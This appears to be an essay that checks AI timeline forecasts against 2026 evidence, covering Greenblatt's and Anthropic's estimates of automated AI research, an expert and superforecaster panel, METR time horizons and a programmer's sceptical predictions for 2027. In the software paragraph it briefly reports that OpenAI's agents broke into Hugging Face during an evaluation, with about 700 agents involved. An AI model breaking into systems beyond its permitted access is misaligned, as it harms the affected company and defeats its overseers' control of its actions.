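In April 2026, Greenblatt reported for Redwood Research that he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. This largely reversed an earlier cut. At the start of 2025 he had given about 25% for almost the same event, but in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he judged very short timelines to be only half as likely as before. Like nearly everyone else, he also underestimated revenue, expecting about $100 billion a year across AI companies by May 2027.

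Anthropic has not formally withdrawn its prediction, but Jack Clark, who confirmed it in September 2025, now sounds less confident. He put the chance of fully automated AI R&D at 60% or more by the end of 2028, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026), and at about 30% by 2027, The Decoder reported in May. If powerful AI must be able to automate AI research, it can't be more likely than that automation, so a 30% chance of the automation by 2027 is inconsistent with a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

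If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, the result will favour Greenblatt over Anthropic by less than two to one (94 ÷ 50). If it has, the result will favour Anthropic by about eight to one (50 ÷ 6).

### What a panel of experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a round that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest when the round opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, which exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two.

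The panel also forecast when AI would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would have reached eight hours around the end of October 2026. At the older pace of seven months, it would get there by about March 2027. METR has published no measurement that could confirm that AI has reached eight hours, but all three forecasts look late. The institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

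The panel's dates for AGI are much later: 2050 for the median expert and 2047 for the median superforecaster, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Respondents must also predict whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, as well as how the technology will develop. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to the panel, because of how it had reported a question framed this way.

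### A sceptic's list, one year early

Taylor Lunt, a programmer, thought *AI 2027* was "way off" and published about twenty predictions of his own, in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025), so that he could gloat at Christmas 2027. The table grades the ones that are easiest to check, with a year left before they come due.

| Prediction for the end of 2027 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Holding |
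| AI has not taken many jobs, except in a few fields | Holding |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Disputed |
| AI can beat many video games it has never played | On course |
| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | In doubt for mathematics |
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Hard to defend |
| People broadly agree that language models are plateauing | No sign of it |

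Some good evidence supports Lunt's view on software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. METR's second trial, in which AI made developers at most 1.2 times as fast, also fits his belief that AI improves his own productivity by less than 25%. The staff surveys at Anthropic are evidence against his view. His prediction about scares has done worse. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR found that about 700 agents took part.

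Lifland told Lunt that he agreed with most of the list in the median case, because *AI 2027* was roughly his 80th percentile for speed. Most of Lunt's predictions could therefore come true without counting against Lifland's forecasts. Lifland disagreed about the plateau and about whether AI could tell novel, funny jokes. The plateau is easier to check, and the evidence so far supports Lifland, since the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising by about 14 to 16 points a year.

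Lunt expected a plateau because he thinks language models are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at the "deep" thinking that unconsciously connects distant ideas. He blames their design. GPT-3 passes information through only 96 layers to produce each word, and loses most of its working state before the next. One reader objected that the brain is no deeper by this measure. The reader reasoned that a person reacts in about 200 milliseconds and a neuron takes about one millisecond to affect its neighbour, so a quick reaction involves at most about 200 steps in a row. People can also think for longer, as can a model that writes out its reasoning, though Lunt considers this a poor substitute.

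OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts are a better test of his theory than an argument about layers, because a new proof of an open problem seems to need the kind of connection he says models can't make. But he makes an exception for accidents, so he could fairly call the results luck if the model attempted a hundred thousand problems, though not if it attempted a thousand.
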